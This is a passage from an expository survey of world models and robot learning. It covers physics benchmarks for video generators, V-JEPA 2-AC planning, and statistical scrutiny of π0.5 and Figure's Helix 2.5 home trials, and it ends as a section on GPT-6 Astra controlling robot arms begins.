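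Researchers can test whether a model has learned a physical law only if they know what data it was trained on, and for a large commercial model only the developer knows that. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) therefore trained their own video generators from scratch on a simulated two-dimensional world. In the simplest task, a ball crosses the screen at constant speed. The model receives three frames, enough to work out the speed, and has to generate the rest.

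For balls within the range of sizes and speeds used for training, the best model's average speed error was 0.012, close to the 0.010 measured on the true videos. For balls outside that range, the error rose to 0.427. More training data did not reliably reduce the out-of-range error. A medium-sized model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 when trained on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos.

The way the models failed suggests that they imitated the nearest training example. One model was trained only on fast balls moving in both directions. When given a slow ball rolling right, it sometimes reversed the ball's direction after the opening frames. Another was trained only on red balls and blue squares. In 1,400 tests with blue balls or red squares, it always turned the balls into squares and the squares into balls. It gave colour priority over shape, which would be a poor rule for a robot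 that trains on blue mugs and then has to pick up a red one.

Two other results are more encouraging. In a collision task, the model's error stayed small when the speeds left out of training lay between speeds it had seen. The models also learned to recombine familiar objects. Kang and colleagues built scenes from eight kinds of object, four at a time, which gives 70 combinations, and tested the models on ten they had never seen. Human reviewers judged 67% of the generated videos physically abnormal after training on 6 combinations, 18% after 30, and 10% after 60. For a smaller model trained on the same 60 combinations, the figure was 24%.

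This ability to recombine weakens Jin's argument about the endless variety of robot jobs. But the best model here was trained on 60 of 70 possible combinations, and no robot will ever be trained on that large a share of the situations in people's homes. The experiment is also two years old, and its largest model had under half a billion parameters. Today's generators are tens of times larger and were trained on vast amounts of real video. They may extrapolate better, or their wider training may just leave fewer situations outside their range, which would still be useful for a robot.

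### Why common video metrics reward appearance

Kang and colleagues found that the share of abnormal videos fell from 67% to 10% as training grew from 6 to 60 combinations. Standard measures of video quality would barely have shown this improvement. Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which compares the statistics of generated and real videos, improved only from 22.1 to 18.7. One model had almost the same FVD on familiar combinations (19.5) as on new ones (19.7), yet reviewers found six times as many abnormal videos among the new ones.

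Metrics that compare pixels have a simpler problem. They give little weight to small objects, even when those are the objects that matter. Suppose a mug fills 1% of the picture, a robot pushes it, and a generated frame leaves it where it was. About 2% of the pixels are wrong, counting both where the mug is and where it ought to be. If each is off by 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the mean squared error is $0.02 \times 0.3^2 = 0.0018$. If another frame has the mug in the right place but the whole picture is too bright by 0.05, its error is $0.05^2 = 0.0025$. Peak signal-to-noise ratio, a common metric based on this error, gives the better score to the frame in which the mug didn't move, 27.4 decibels versus 26.0.

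Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, argue that other popular metrics also fail to measure physical realism. FVD does not penalise physically implausible actions, and LPIPS tracks human judgements of visual similarity. They also decided against using vision-language models as judges because they found these models not yet sensitive enough to violations of physics. Optimising for any of these scores makes video sharper and steadier but may not make its physics more accurate.

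### Predictions checked against real experiments

Motamed and colleagues instead filmed real experiments and asked models to continue the footage. Their test, Physics-IQ, has 66 scenarios, each filmed from three angles. In one, a chain of dominoes falls until it reaches a rubber duck in the middle. A model receives either a single frame or the first three seconds, usually with a text description, and generates the next five seconds.

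The scoring looks mainly at where and when things move. A program marks every pixel that changes from frame to frame, then measures how far the marked regions overlap in the real and generated videos. The researchers filmed each experiment twice, because even the same set-up never plays out identically. In the revised version of the test, the score for one video is

$$s = \frac{1}{4}\left[\min\left(1, \frac{r_{\text{pixel}}}{v_{\text{pixel}}}\right) + \sum_{k=1}^{3} \min\left(1, \frac{v_k}{r_k}\right)\right].$$

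The three values $v_k$ measure how well the generated video's motion matches the first take in location, in location and timing, and in location and amount. The values $r_k$ are the same measures for the second real take. The first term makes the same comparison using pixel error, where lower is better. A score of 100% means the generated video came as close to the first take as a repeat of the experiment did.

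In the original Physics-IQ study, the best of a set of early models scored 29.5%, and a model's score was unrelated to how realistic its videos looked. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) later found in *Physics-IQ Verified* that 69 of the 198 test videos had unclear descriptions and 59 showed movement unrelated to the experiment. After they corrected these faults and changed the scoring, the ranking of six models shifted considerably, with scores between about 25% and 35%.

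A commercial model's test scores can also change over time. With the original descriptions, OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 40.6 in October 2025 and 15.7 in April 2026. OpenAI had not published the model's weights, so outsiders could not tell what had changed.

The table gives scores on the corrected test from studies published in 2026.

| System | From one frame | From three seconds of video | Reported by |
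|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2, improved descriptions | 26.5 | not tested | Rädsch and colleagues |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 30.2 | 38.8 | *World Models Need a Physical Registry* |
| Cosmos 3 Super, expanded descriptions | 42.7 | 48.0 | *World Models Need a Physical Registry* |
| Cosmos 3 Nano with a separate forecast, expanded descriptions, best of ten | 45.8 | 52.1 | *World Models Need a Physical Registry* |
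| MiniMax H3 | 39.8 | 37.7 | *World Models Need a Physical Registry* |

*Get the Next Moment Right* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the generator MiniMax H3 scored 36.4 when given one frame and 42.9 when given three seconds of video. That 6.5-point gap within one model is a reason not to read much into differences of a few points. Seeing motion usually helps a great deal, because a single frame does not show how fast anything is moving. Another generator, LTX-2.5, rose from 25.4 to 44.7 with three seconds of video.

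A model can do well on tests of physical plausibility and still predict outcomes poorly. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Nano scored 4.50 out of 5 on the WorldModelBench physics checks, but about 30 out of 100 on Physics-IQ Verified when given one frame. The two tests use different scenes, so the scores are not directly comparable. Physics-IQ can also be too harsh, because a physically valid prediction loses points if it differs from the recorded outcome. But predicting some valid outcome is not enough for a robot, which has to deal with the one that occurs.

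Liu and colleagues reviewed 100 videos from each of two video generators and found that most failures were missing or replaced events, which then caused errors in speed and position. In one video, a ball that should have rolled down a glass panel moved back onto the table instead. Their remedy uses GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's language model, to predict the next physical event. The video model generates a short clip of that event, a program checks whether it occurred, and the system plans again from the new frames. This raised scores by 2 to 9 points across three generators. A language model could therefore supply part of the missing knowledge, but this fixed only some of the failures.

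### Three dimensions and objects out of sight

A generated video can look right in every frame and still not match any possible arrangement of solid objects. When a camera moves sideways by a distance $b$, a point at depth $Z$ shifts across the image by $fb/Z$ pixels, where $f$ depends on the lens. With $f = 600$ pixels and a movement of 10 centimetres, a mug half a metre away shifts by 120 pixels, while a wall 3 metres away shifts by 20. If the video moves the mug by 110 pixels instead, few viewers will notice, but the implied distance to the mug becomes 54.5 centimetres. A gripper guided by that distance will close 4.5 centimetres beyond the mug.

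A model must also remember objects that leave the camera's view and keep updating their state. If a robot turns away from a table and back, the cup should still be there. A ball that rolls behind a sofa should come out at the other end a moment later, and a pan left on the stove should get hotter. *WoW* (Chi, Jia and colleagues, 2025) attributes failures of this kind to limited memory. Many video models carry the state of the world forward in a single image or a small set of tokens, so they generate details that contradict what they showed earlier.

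VSI-Bench, a widely used test of spatial memory, gives multimodal language models questions about video tours of real rooms, such as how many chairs there are or whether the stove or the sofa is closer to the fridge. *Thinking in Space* (Yang et al., 2024) introduced the test, with more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos. The best model at the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored about 45%, while people scored 79% on a subset of the questions. A year later, some of the same researchers trained a much smaller model, Cambrian-S, on spatial questions and raised the score to about 67%, which suggests that much of the original gap came from a lack of suitable training. Cambrian-S still did poorly when it had to keep track of objects through very long videos.

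The scoring is lenient by the standards of robotics. A distance estimate that is 10% off gets most of the credit, which at one metre is an error of 10 centimetres. A coarse world model can offer enough precision to choose which room to search or which side of the table to approach from.

### Choosing actions by prediction

None of these tests asks a model to compare the effects of different actions. V-JEPA 2-AC, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) describe in *V-JEPA 2*, was built to do that on a real robot arm. (The letters AC stand for "action-conditioned".)

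Training has two stages. The basic V-JEPA 2 model first learns from more than a million hours of internet video, without any robot commands. The researchers then freeze it and train a second network on less than 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. This network learns to predict the encoding of the next camera image from the encoding of the current one, the arm's position and an action. The recordings need no labels for the task or for success, and a fumbled grasp is as useful as a clean one because it also shows what the action did.

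To act, the robot needs a picture of the goal, such as the cup in its new place. It then repeats this cycle:

1. The model encodes the current camera image and the goal image.
2. The planner draws hundreds of candidate actions at random. Each is a small change in the gripper's position, angle and opening.
3. For every candidate $a$, the second network predicts the encoding $\hat{z}(a)$ of the image that would follow.
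4. The planner scores each candidate by the distance $\lVert \hat{z}(a) - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert_1$ between that prediction and the goal. Smaller is better.
5. It draws new candidates close to the best ones and scores those, for ten rounds.
6. The arm executes the best action, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle starts again.

The predictions are not rendered as images, which saves a lot of computing. The planner needed about 16 seconds per action with 800 candidates per round. A Cosmos video generator in the same role took about four minutes per action with only 80 candidates per round.

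Researchers tested the system zero-shot in two laboratories, with no training data from either place or from the robot arms there. It moved the gripper to a target position every time. It grasped a cup in 65% of attempts and a box in 25%. When it had to pick up an object and place it elsewhere, it succeeded 80% of the time with the cup and 65% with the box. Octo, a policy trained by imitation, succeeded at the same task 15% of the time with the cup and 10% with the box.

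Surprisingly, the robot succeeded more often at the longer task with the box than at the grasp alone. This may be because the longer task came with intermediate goal pictures, or it may be chance, since each figure rests on only ten attempts per laboratory. Five successes in 20 are compatible with a true success rate of about 11% to 47%. Still, perfect reaching and weaker grasping are consistent with a coarse model, because moving through free air tolerates an error of a centimetre, whereas to grasp the box the gripper had to open wide enough before it closed in.

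The researchers list several limits. The system was sensitive to the camera's position because it had to infer from the image which way each command would move the arm. As plans get longer, prediction errors build up and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. Giving instructions as a picture of the goal is also awkward, since someone who wants a kitchen tidied rarely has a photograph of it tidy.

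### Models that predict video and actions together

V-JEPA 2-AC has to search for its actions, while other systems generate a video of the task going well and derive the movements from it. In WoW, a 14-billion-parameter video model predicts the next frames, and a separate network infers the gripper movement that would lead from one frame to the next. A vision-language model checks the generated video and rewrites the instruction if the result looks wrong.

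Chi and colleagues built WoW to test the idea that physical intuition requires acting on things, as it does in animals, rather than only watching. They trained it on 2 million robot recordings, covering 5,275 tasks and 12 types of robot. On their own benchmark of 606 robot scenes, WoW had the best overall results, scoring about 80% on physical laws and 97% on following instructions. This only weakly supports the idea, because the competing models differed in more than their training data. A fair test would train the same model on equal amounts of watching and acting. WoW also still produced what the researchers call physical hallucinations, because it had learned a range of plausible outcomes and sometimes sampled a bad one.

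In 2026 researchers began to merge the two steps into world action models, which output future video and robot movements together. The best-known early example is DreamZero, from NVIDIA's *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026). It adapts a 14-billion-parameter video generator already trained on ordinary footage. In trials on real robots, it did more than twice as well as leading vision-language-action models on new tasks and in new places. With heavy optimisation, it could update its plan about seven times a second. That is far faster than V-JEPA 2-AC, but still only the pace of the slow layer in a humanoid's control stack. After each short burst of movement, DreamZero replaces the frames it predicted with those the camera recorded, so its visual errors don't carry over into the next prediction.

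DreamZero's advantage may arise because predicting the future helps the robot choose better actions, or because learning to predict video teaches the network more about motion than a vision-language model learns from captions and still images. If the second explanation is right, a robot could save time by not generating video after training.

Navigation demands less of such models because moving and turning don't require them to get friction or grip right. In *EmbodiedWorld-200K*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent inside a video world model that responded to the agent's commands to move and turn. The agent then planned routes better in scenes outside its original training data. The researchers chose these actions partly because current video world models already support them directly.

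### Rough predictions and feedback

A common objection to all of these systems is that their predictions are too coarse for physical control. The usual reply is that a robot keeps observing as it acts, so it can correct a rough prediction.

Arithmetic supports the reply in some cases. Suppose a gripper is 100 millimetres from a cup, and the model misjudges every movement by 20%. One blind movement leaves the gripper 20 millimetres off. If the robot looks again and tries to move the remaining distance, the gripper ends 4 millimetres off, and a third movement reduces the error to 0.8 millimetres. In general, an error of a fraction $e$ per movement leaves $e^n$ of the original distance after $n$ movements, which shrinks quickly as long as $e$ is well below one. A planner can work with even less accuracy, because it only has to rank the candidate actions correctly. If the model overestimates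 every movement by the same amount, the best candidate may still rank first.

The reply holds only if the robot can see its error. If its estimate of the cup's distance is always 5 millimetres short, looking again won't reveal the error, and the gripper will stop 5 millimetres short every time. Errors are even harder to see during grasping, because the hand often blocks the camera's view just before the fingers touch the object. Touch sensors would help, but V-JEPA 2-AC and most video models don't use them.

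It also assumes that the model predicts the right kind of event. Feedback is much better at correcting how far a robot moves than at correcting a wrong prediction of what will happen. In the example, the robot moved too far or not far enough, but in most of the failures that Liu and colleagues found, the expected event did not happen or a different one did. If the model expects a tall mug of tea to slide when pushed and it tips over instead, the next camera image will show this accurately, but only after the tea has spilled.

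Speed is another limit. At 16 seconds per action, three corrections take 48 seconds. That is fine for a cup standing on a table, but the robot still needs its fast layers to catch one that slips.

The objection is therefore too strong as a general claim. Coarse predictions with frequent feedback are already good enough for reaching, navigation, and many simple pick-and-place tasks. Results are weak at contact, which is consistent with the objection. It is uncertain whether better video models will close that gap. The survey *World Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether passive video can teach a model how an environment works at all, or whether the model needs to intervene in the environment.

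### What tests without a robot leave out

Motamed and colleagues give the main reason for doubt about passive video, which is that it doesn't show a model what an intervention would have changed. A model trained only on such video therefore has trouble distinguishing causes from coincidences. Umbrellas and wet streets often appear together in footage, but the footage doesn't show that closing the umbrellas would leave the streets wet. A test that only requires predicting what happens next has the same limitation, so a model can score well on it without being able to identify which of its own actions matter.

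Video also can't show everything that determines a physical outcome. Kang and colleagues found cases in which a difference of about one pixel determined whether a ball passed through a gap or got stuck. However well a robot predicts video, it can't see whether a closed milk carton is full, but force sensors would detect the weight a moment after the robot started to lift it. Tests on video alone can therefore make a physical task look harder than it is for a machine that can touch things.

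More often, these tests make physical tasks look easier than they are. The model gets a well-framed video from a steady camera and has no time limit. Its mistakes also don't affect what it sees next, whereas a robot's do, as Ross and Bagnell showed for imitation learning.

Nobody has established how scores on these tests relate to success on a robot. A linear probe of V-JEPA 2 separates possible from impossible events only 58% of the time, yet a planner built on the same family of models reached its target in every trial. GPT-6 Astra, which supplied the physical expectations in Liu and colleagues' system, has also controlled real robot arms, which is a more direct test of its physical knowledge. Until someone measures the same models on both kinds of test, a ten-point rise on Physics-IQ is a reason to try a model on a robot, but it gives a buyer little information about how often the robot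 will drop things.

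## Trials of robots in homes they were not trained in

A developer can estimate how often a robot will drop things in an unfamiliar home by having it repeat the same task many times in several such homes and counting the drops. Until recently, few did. Black, Brown and colleagues note in *π0.5* that researchers usually tested vision-language-action models in places that closely matched the training data. Their own 2025 trial covered long household jobs in new homes, and Figure ran a larger one in September 2026. Both teams were testing their own company's product, so a test by outsiders comes first here.

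### Small changes to a familiar scene

In 2025, Senyu Fei and colleagues built LIBERO-Plus, a modified version of LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks. LIBERO's test scenes look much like its training scenes, and the best VLAs succeed about 95% of the time. LIBERO-Plus varies seven features, including the camera's viewpoint, the layout of the objects, the lighting, the robot's starting pose and the wording of the instruction. Modest changes to the viewpoint or the starting pose brought success below 30%.

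Rewording the instruction hardly affected the models' performance because, as further experiments showed, they tended to ignore the instruction altogether. A model can still succeed this way when the scene makes the task obvious, but in a real kitchen dozens of tasks are possible.

These models had practised on a narrow range of scenes, so the result leaves open whether broader training would cure the problem.

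### π0.5 and its hundred training homes

In April 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence tried broader training with π0.5, a successor to its π0 model. The company's announcement, *π0.5* (2025), says most commercial robots work in factories and warehouses because a method that generalises weakly can still do very well when a robot never leaves one building and its objects stay in known places. The company wanted π0.5 to perform ordinary chores in new places, and did not aim for new skills or great dexterity.

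The robots in the trial had a wheeled base, two arms with simple grippers, and four cameras. Black and colleagues recorded about 400 hours of such robots doing household tasks in about 100 homes. This was the most relevant data they had, yet it supplied only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from elsewhere:

- arms fixed to a table or stand, which are light enough to carry from house to house, so the team could record them in a wider range of homes;
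- many types of robot doing laboratory tasks, from folding shirts to grinding coffee beans;
- images from the web, with captions, questions and answers, and the locations of objects;
- labels that name each stage of a longer job, such as "pick up the pillow".

In the second phase, the researchers added sessions in which a person coached the robot through a job in words, one step at a time.

When someone asks the robot to clean the bedroom, π0.5 first writes down a subtask and then moves. Let $\ell$ be the request, $\hat{\ell}$ the subtask, $o$ the camera images and joint positions, and $a$ the movements. Then

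$$\pi(a, \hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell) = \pi(a \mid o, \hat{\ell})\;\pi(\hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell).$$

The request $\ell$ does not appear in the first factor on the right. Once the model has chosen the subtask "pick up the pillow", the movements it produces depend only on that phrase and the robot's sensor readings. Any recording of an arm picking up a pillow can therefore improve the movements, whatever larger job it was part of. Web images and coaching can improve the choice of subtask. The model produces movements in chunks of 50, which cover one second. Simple motor controllers carry them out, with no separate system for planning paths or detecting collisions.

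The researchers tested the robots in three real homes that were absent from the training data. The robots had to put dishes in the sink, clothes in a laundry basket and loose items in a drawer, with ten trials of each task in each home. Many of these tasks took two to five minutes, and the researchers report consistent success. They scored the robots on roughly the share of steps completed, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink got about 50%. For controlled comparisons, they used mock kitchens and bedrooms that were also new to the model, and the results resembled those in the real homes.

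In the mock rooms, the researchers compared versions of the model whose mobile-robot recordings came from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 locations. Each version saw the same number of distinct examples, so any difference came from the variety of locations. Average performance generally improved as the number of locations increased. The version with recordings from 104 locations did about as well as a control trained on recordings from the test rooms.

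That control estimates how well the robot does when nothing about the room is new, so the gap between it and the other versions measures how much worse the robot does in an unfamiliar room. With 104 training locations, little of the gap remained. Versions trained only on mobile-robot recordings, without data from many other robots, tasks and objects, did much worse. This was true even of a version that had trained in the test rooms.

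The researchers then retrained the model with one source of data left out at a time, a procedure called ablation. In one test, the robot had to pick a named object from a kitchen counter and put it in a drawer or the sink. The researchers counted how often the robot reached for the right object and how often it also put the object in the right place.

| Training data | Familiar kinds of object: right object chosen | Familiar kinds: task done | Unfamiliar kinds: right object chosen | Unfamiliar kinds: task done |
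|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86% | 83% | 94% | 94% |
| Without web data | 86% | 82% | 80% | 74% |
| Without laboratory data from other robots | 74% | 67% | 67% | 49% |
| Without fixed arms in many homes | 66% | 57% | 33% | 31% |

With unfamiliar kinds of object, leaving out the fixed-arm data cut instruction-following from 94% to 33%. Leaving out the web data reduced it far less, which is surprising because captioned images seem the obvious place to learn a new object's name. The last two columns suggest why the robot failed. Without the fixed-arm data, it mostly reached for the wrong object, but it nearly always finished the job when it chose correctly. Without the laboratory data, it chose correctly twice as often but then failed in about a quarter of those cases, which looks more like a problem with handling.

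The full model scored higher on unfamiliar kinds of object than on familiar ones, either because the two sets differed in difficulty or because chance played a part. Differences of about ten points in this table therefore deserve little weight, but a drop of 61 points deserves more.

The team also tried other ways of choosing the subtasks. GPT-4, a general-purpose language model then two years old, did worst. The full π0.5 did better than a version in which a human expert chose every subtask, perhaps because the expert had a poorer sense of what the robot's arms could do.

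Many of the remaining failures were mundane. The robot had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and with cabinets that were physically hard to open, and its own arm sometimes blocked its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe. It sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away. The model also had little memory, which matters for jobs that span several rooms or depend on where something is kept.

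A later model from Physical Intelligence, π0.7, can follow varied instructions in unfamiliar places, including multi-stage tasks with kitchen appliances. It can also fold laundry with a robot on which it was not trained to do that task. In separate work, the company found that video of people helped a model more if the model had first trained on a large and varied set of robot recordings. Without that earlier training, the model represented human and robot data quite separately, but with more of it the representations overlapped, and performance in new situations rose with the overlap.

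### Helix 2.5 in thirty rented homes

Figure worked in the opposite order, starting with human behaviour and then moving to robot tasks. Its earlier model, Helix 02, could unload a dishwasher, but had learned from data collected in the place where it would work. To test Helix 2.5, the company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where it had collected no training data, and sent in its Figure 03 humanoid. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, called the ability to generalize the "holy grail for robotics" when he announced the results.

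The company's write-up is *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*. Park (2026) gives its rules and counts in a Korean summary, *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*.

| Task | Counts as done when | Time allowed | With pre-training on human behaviour | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the bed | Both pillows and both upper corners of the duvet are at the head of the bed, and the duvet is spread out | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
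| Fold towels | All four are folded and in the basket | 3 minutes per towel | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Tidy the living room | All 13 to 15 toys are in the basket | 1 minute per toy | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| All three | | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure's text gives 9% for the last figure, but the counts in its own chart work out at 8.3%.

The headline success rates include no partial credit. A towel that the robot folded but did not get into the basket counted as a failure, and so did any trial where a person had to step in for safety. Before each trial, people scattered the toys over the floor, sofa and tables, dropped the towels without arranging them, and messed up the bedding.

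"Zero-shot" here means that the homes and objects were new to the robot, though the tasks were not. Figure bought or set aside the toys, towels and bedding beforehand, and an AI model and then a person checked that none of them appeared in the data for the three tasks. The robot had to use whatever sofas, beds and work surfaces it found in each home. Figure had collected examples of all three tasks in other places and used them to fine-tune the pre-trained network (train it further on a smaller, more specific set of data). It fine-tuned a separate network for each task, and each network stayed the same in all 30 homes. Nobody tested whether a single network could do all three tasks on request, or whether it could do a fourth.

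The policy in the last column had the same architecture, task data and training method but started from random weights, so the comparison isolates the effect of pre-training well. However, that policy is easy to beat, since a network that learns only from examples of a few tasks has little chance to learn how homes vary. A control that started from a vision-language model, as Helix 02 and π0.5 did, would have shown whether human behaviour is a better starting point than text and images from the web, which is a more interesting question for anyone deciding how to train a robot.

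The pre-training used only Index, Figure's collection of videos of people doing everyday things. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, contributors had uploaded more than 16 million videos and were adding 30 minutes of video every second. By October, Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, put the rate at 35 minutes per second, with more than 90,000 people contributing each week. Even at the lower rate, Index gains 400 hours of video, the length of π0.5's mobile-robot recordings, in about 13 minutes. But an hour of Index video is not equivalent to an hour of robot recordings, because a video of a person folding a towel contains no motor commands.

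Figure also says that none of the three test tasks made up more than 1.90% of the pre-training data, according to the Chinese outlet Tencent Tech's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. Because the collection is very large, even that share could include a great deal of towel-folding, which the statistic is meant to rule out. At 30 minutes of data per second, one day's uploads come to about 43,000 hours, and 1.9% of that is about 820 hours, twice the length of all of π0.5's mobile-robot recordings.

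### What 420 trials can establish

If all 420 trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 56% success rate would be about 52% to 61%. This is roughly the range of true success rates that fit the data, and it accounts only for chance.

They were not independent, because trials in the same home share its furniture, floor and light. If a bed stands so close to the wall that the robot can't get past, every attempt to make it may fail. Fourteen trials in one home then carry less information than one trial in each of fourteen homes. Statisticians describe the loss with the design effect,

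$$D = 1 + (m - 1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of trials per home, here 14 on average, and $\rho$ is the correlation between trials in the same home. The interval becomes wider by a factor of $\sqrt{D}$.

| Correlation within a home | Number of independent trials with the same information | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 420 | 52% to 61% |
| 0.1 | 183 | 49% to 64% |
| 0.3 | 86 | 46% to 67% |
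| 1 | 30 | 39% to 74% |

The last row shows the extreme case, in which the robot either always succeeds or always fails in a given home. That cannot be right here, because the robot did better at some tasks than at others, but telling which of the other rows is closest would require results for each home. All the intervals are well above the untrained control's 8%, so pre-training clearly helped. A fall from 56% to 50% in the next trial, however, might be due to chance.

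Figure's executives emphasised that the robot succeeded at least once in each of the 30 homes, according to the Chinese outlet iFanr (爱范儿) in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). That is a weak claim, because with about 14 trials per home, a robot with an 80% chance of failing each trial would still have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in a given home.

The intervals also account only for chance, not for how typical the homes were. According to the same iFanr article, rented homes provide different layouts but not necessarily the mess of daily life, such as Lego on the carpet or a charging cable stuck in the sofa. The thirty homes were all in one prosperous region, so they are not a random sample. Still, they are ten times as many real homes as π0.5 was tested in, and balance and access are harder for a humanoid walking around a bed than for a robot on wheels.

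### Lower prediction error and more finished tasks

Figure's larger claim was that its models improve predictably as Index grows. The company pre-trained four models of the same size on subsets of Index, with each subset twice as large as the last, and kept the later training the same. Each doubling improved the model's predictions of the robot's next action. Figure used the three runs with less data to forecast the error of the fourth before training it. The forecast was off by 0.54% of the difference between the highest and lowest errors across the four runs.

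The forecast was a real test because it was made in advance, and most robotics research includes no such test. But it extended only one doubling ahead, and it forecast prediction error rather than the share of beds made. Prediction error can fall without the robot completing more tasks because, as Ross and Bagnell pointed out, a robot's own mistakes take it outside its training data. A policy could get steadily better at predicting the ordinary steps of folding a towel and still fail when the towel slides behind the table.

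In other research with video of people, lower prediction error was associated with better performance on real robots, so it is probably somewhat informative about that performance. However, the success rates for Helix 2.5 compare only two conditions, with and without Index, which is too few to show how success grows with data or where it levels off. The location study for π0.5 was much smaller, but it measured completed steps on physical robots at six levels of variety.

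If the robot's failures on different toys were independent, a 40% chance of collecting all 14 would correspond to a success rate of roughly 93.7% per toy. To collect all 14 nine times out of ten, the robot would need a rate of roughly 99.25%, which means failing about an eighth as often. Part of that reduction could come from the robot noticing a missed toy and going back for it.

### The dispute over reliability

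Competitors objected within days. *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), an article in the Chinese outlet GeekPark (极客公园), describes two of their criticisms. The article's writer also thought the rented homes looked rather like 30 well-lit show flats.

The first came from Tony Zhao, who heads Sunday Robotics and helped develop ACT, one of the methods that popularised action chunking. Zhao argued that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation, and pointed to the 183 failures. His company is also developing a home robot, so he is not neutral, but he is right on this point. Nobody could leave a robot with that record alone among glassware, children and pets, and an owner who has to check every job saves less time than one would expect from the success rate.

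The strict scoring makes the robot's performance look a little worse than it would seem in practice, because a robot that leaves one of 14 toys under the sofa fails the trial despite having done most of the work. It also counts a forgotten toy and an emergency stop as equal failures, though an owner would mind the emergency stop far more. The 56% figure does not show how common emergency stops were.

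Sunday had published a much higher success rate for its ACT-2 model, which folded 778 of 785 garments (99.1%) without help. This is not directly comparable with Figure's 62% for towels, because each Sunday trial was one garment, while each Figure trial was four towels in a row, all of which also had to end up in the basket. If each towel is an independent attempt, 62% for four towels corresponds to about 89% for one. Sunday's failure rate per item is still less than a tenth of Figure's, so the length of the trial does not explain the whole difference. The rest could come from a better robot or an easier test. Finding out which would require testing both robots on the same laundry in the same unfamiliar homes, with the same time limits.

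Nikolai Ensslen, a co-founder and former chief executive of the motion-control company Synapticon who now works on humanoids, went further than Zhao. He gave Figure credit for publishing its success rates but argued that those rates are evidence that imitation learning does not generalise. He considers a system to generalise only if it works every time in a new place, so by his standard a robot that fails at 44% of its tasks has not generalised.

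That definition combines generalisation and reliability, which are worth separating. Generalisation concerns how much a policy's results differ between familiar and unfamiliar places, while reliability is how often it succeeds in either. A robot that completed 56% of its tasks both in the laboratory and everywhere else would generalise perfectly but still be unreliable.

The evidence fits this view better than Ensslen's. π0.5 did about as well in new rooms as a control that had trained in them. Figure also compared Helix 2.5 with a Helix 02 policy that had learned the same task from data collected at its own test site. According to 腾讯科技, Helix 2.5 reached a comparable success rate in homes it had never seen, with half as much task data. If both comparisons hold up, many of these robots' failures come from the difficulty of the task and would also occur in familiar rooms. The jump from 8%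 to 56% is also hard to reconcile with the view that imitation cannot generalise, since pre-training on examples of human behaviour was the only thing that changed.

LIBERO-Plus showed that a narrowly trained policy needs a familiar scene, which helps explain why robots stay in warehouses. For a policy trained as broadly as π0.5 or Helix 2.5, a known building may matter less than short tasks, mistakes that do little harm, and a worker nearby who can pick up what the robot drops.

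A narrower form of Ensslen's objection still holds. Imitation may fail to teach recovery, as Goyal's measurements of growing errors suggest, and a robot needs recovery most in situations that nobody demonstrated. Helix 2.5 shows some ability to recover. When a grasp or a fold goes wrong, it may step back, change its stance or walk round to the other side of the bed. In 183 trials, such corrections were evidently not enough. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robots to follow the path of language models, with large-scale imitation first and then reinforcement learning, in which the policy improves by trial and error in simulation. If Vedder is right, the 56% came from a robot that had received only the first part of its training.

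## Trials of general-purpose language models as robot controllers

π0.5 and Helix 2.5 learned to move from recordings of robots and people at work. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a general language model that the company promoted for coding, computer use and 3D modelling. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, recounts how the 3D models made people wonder whether Astra could also handle a robot. The following week, an OpenAI employee showed it painting the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, and others soon had it slicing cucumbers and driving a car around a parking lot.

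Language models had planned tasks for robots since SayCan, but other software had to produce the movements, and attempts to do without it had mostly failed. In July 2026, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) gave several language models control of bodies ranging from simulated toys to a real four-legged robot. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best success rate from that work was 5.5% on LIBERO's simulated tabletop tasks.

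Zhang and colleagues then ran Astra through 2,100 trials on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark with 42 tasks for a pair of robot arms. Astra finished 22.5% of the trials, while the older GPT-5.5 finished 0.9% with the same software. Astra also ranked above all 40 specialised robot policies on the leaderboard, the best of which finished 19.3%. This last comparison favoured Astra somewhat, because only the language models received a description of each task and its scoring stages.

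### From camera image to joint angles

In these trials, the robot repeated the following cycle up to 100 times per attempt:

1. The software sends Astra the instruction, pictures from a head camera and two wrist cameras, the measured positions of both arms, and a text record of the attempt so far.
2. Astra reasons about the scene and replies with a target for one or both grippers. A full target has seven numbers per gripper: three for position, three for orientation, and one for how far the gripper should open.
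3. Conventional software works out which joint angles would put the gripper there, a calculation called inverse kinematics. If it rejects the target, Astra gets an error message and the arm stays still.
4. The arm moves to the target.
5. The cameras take new pictures, and the software reports how far the gripper ended up from where Astra wanted it.

No trained robot policy takes part. Astra decides where the hand should go, and ordinary geometry and motor control do the rest.

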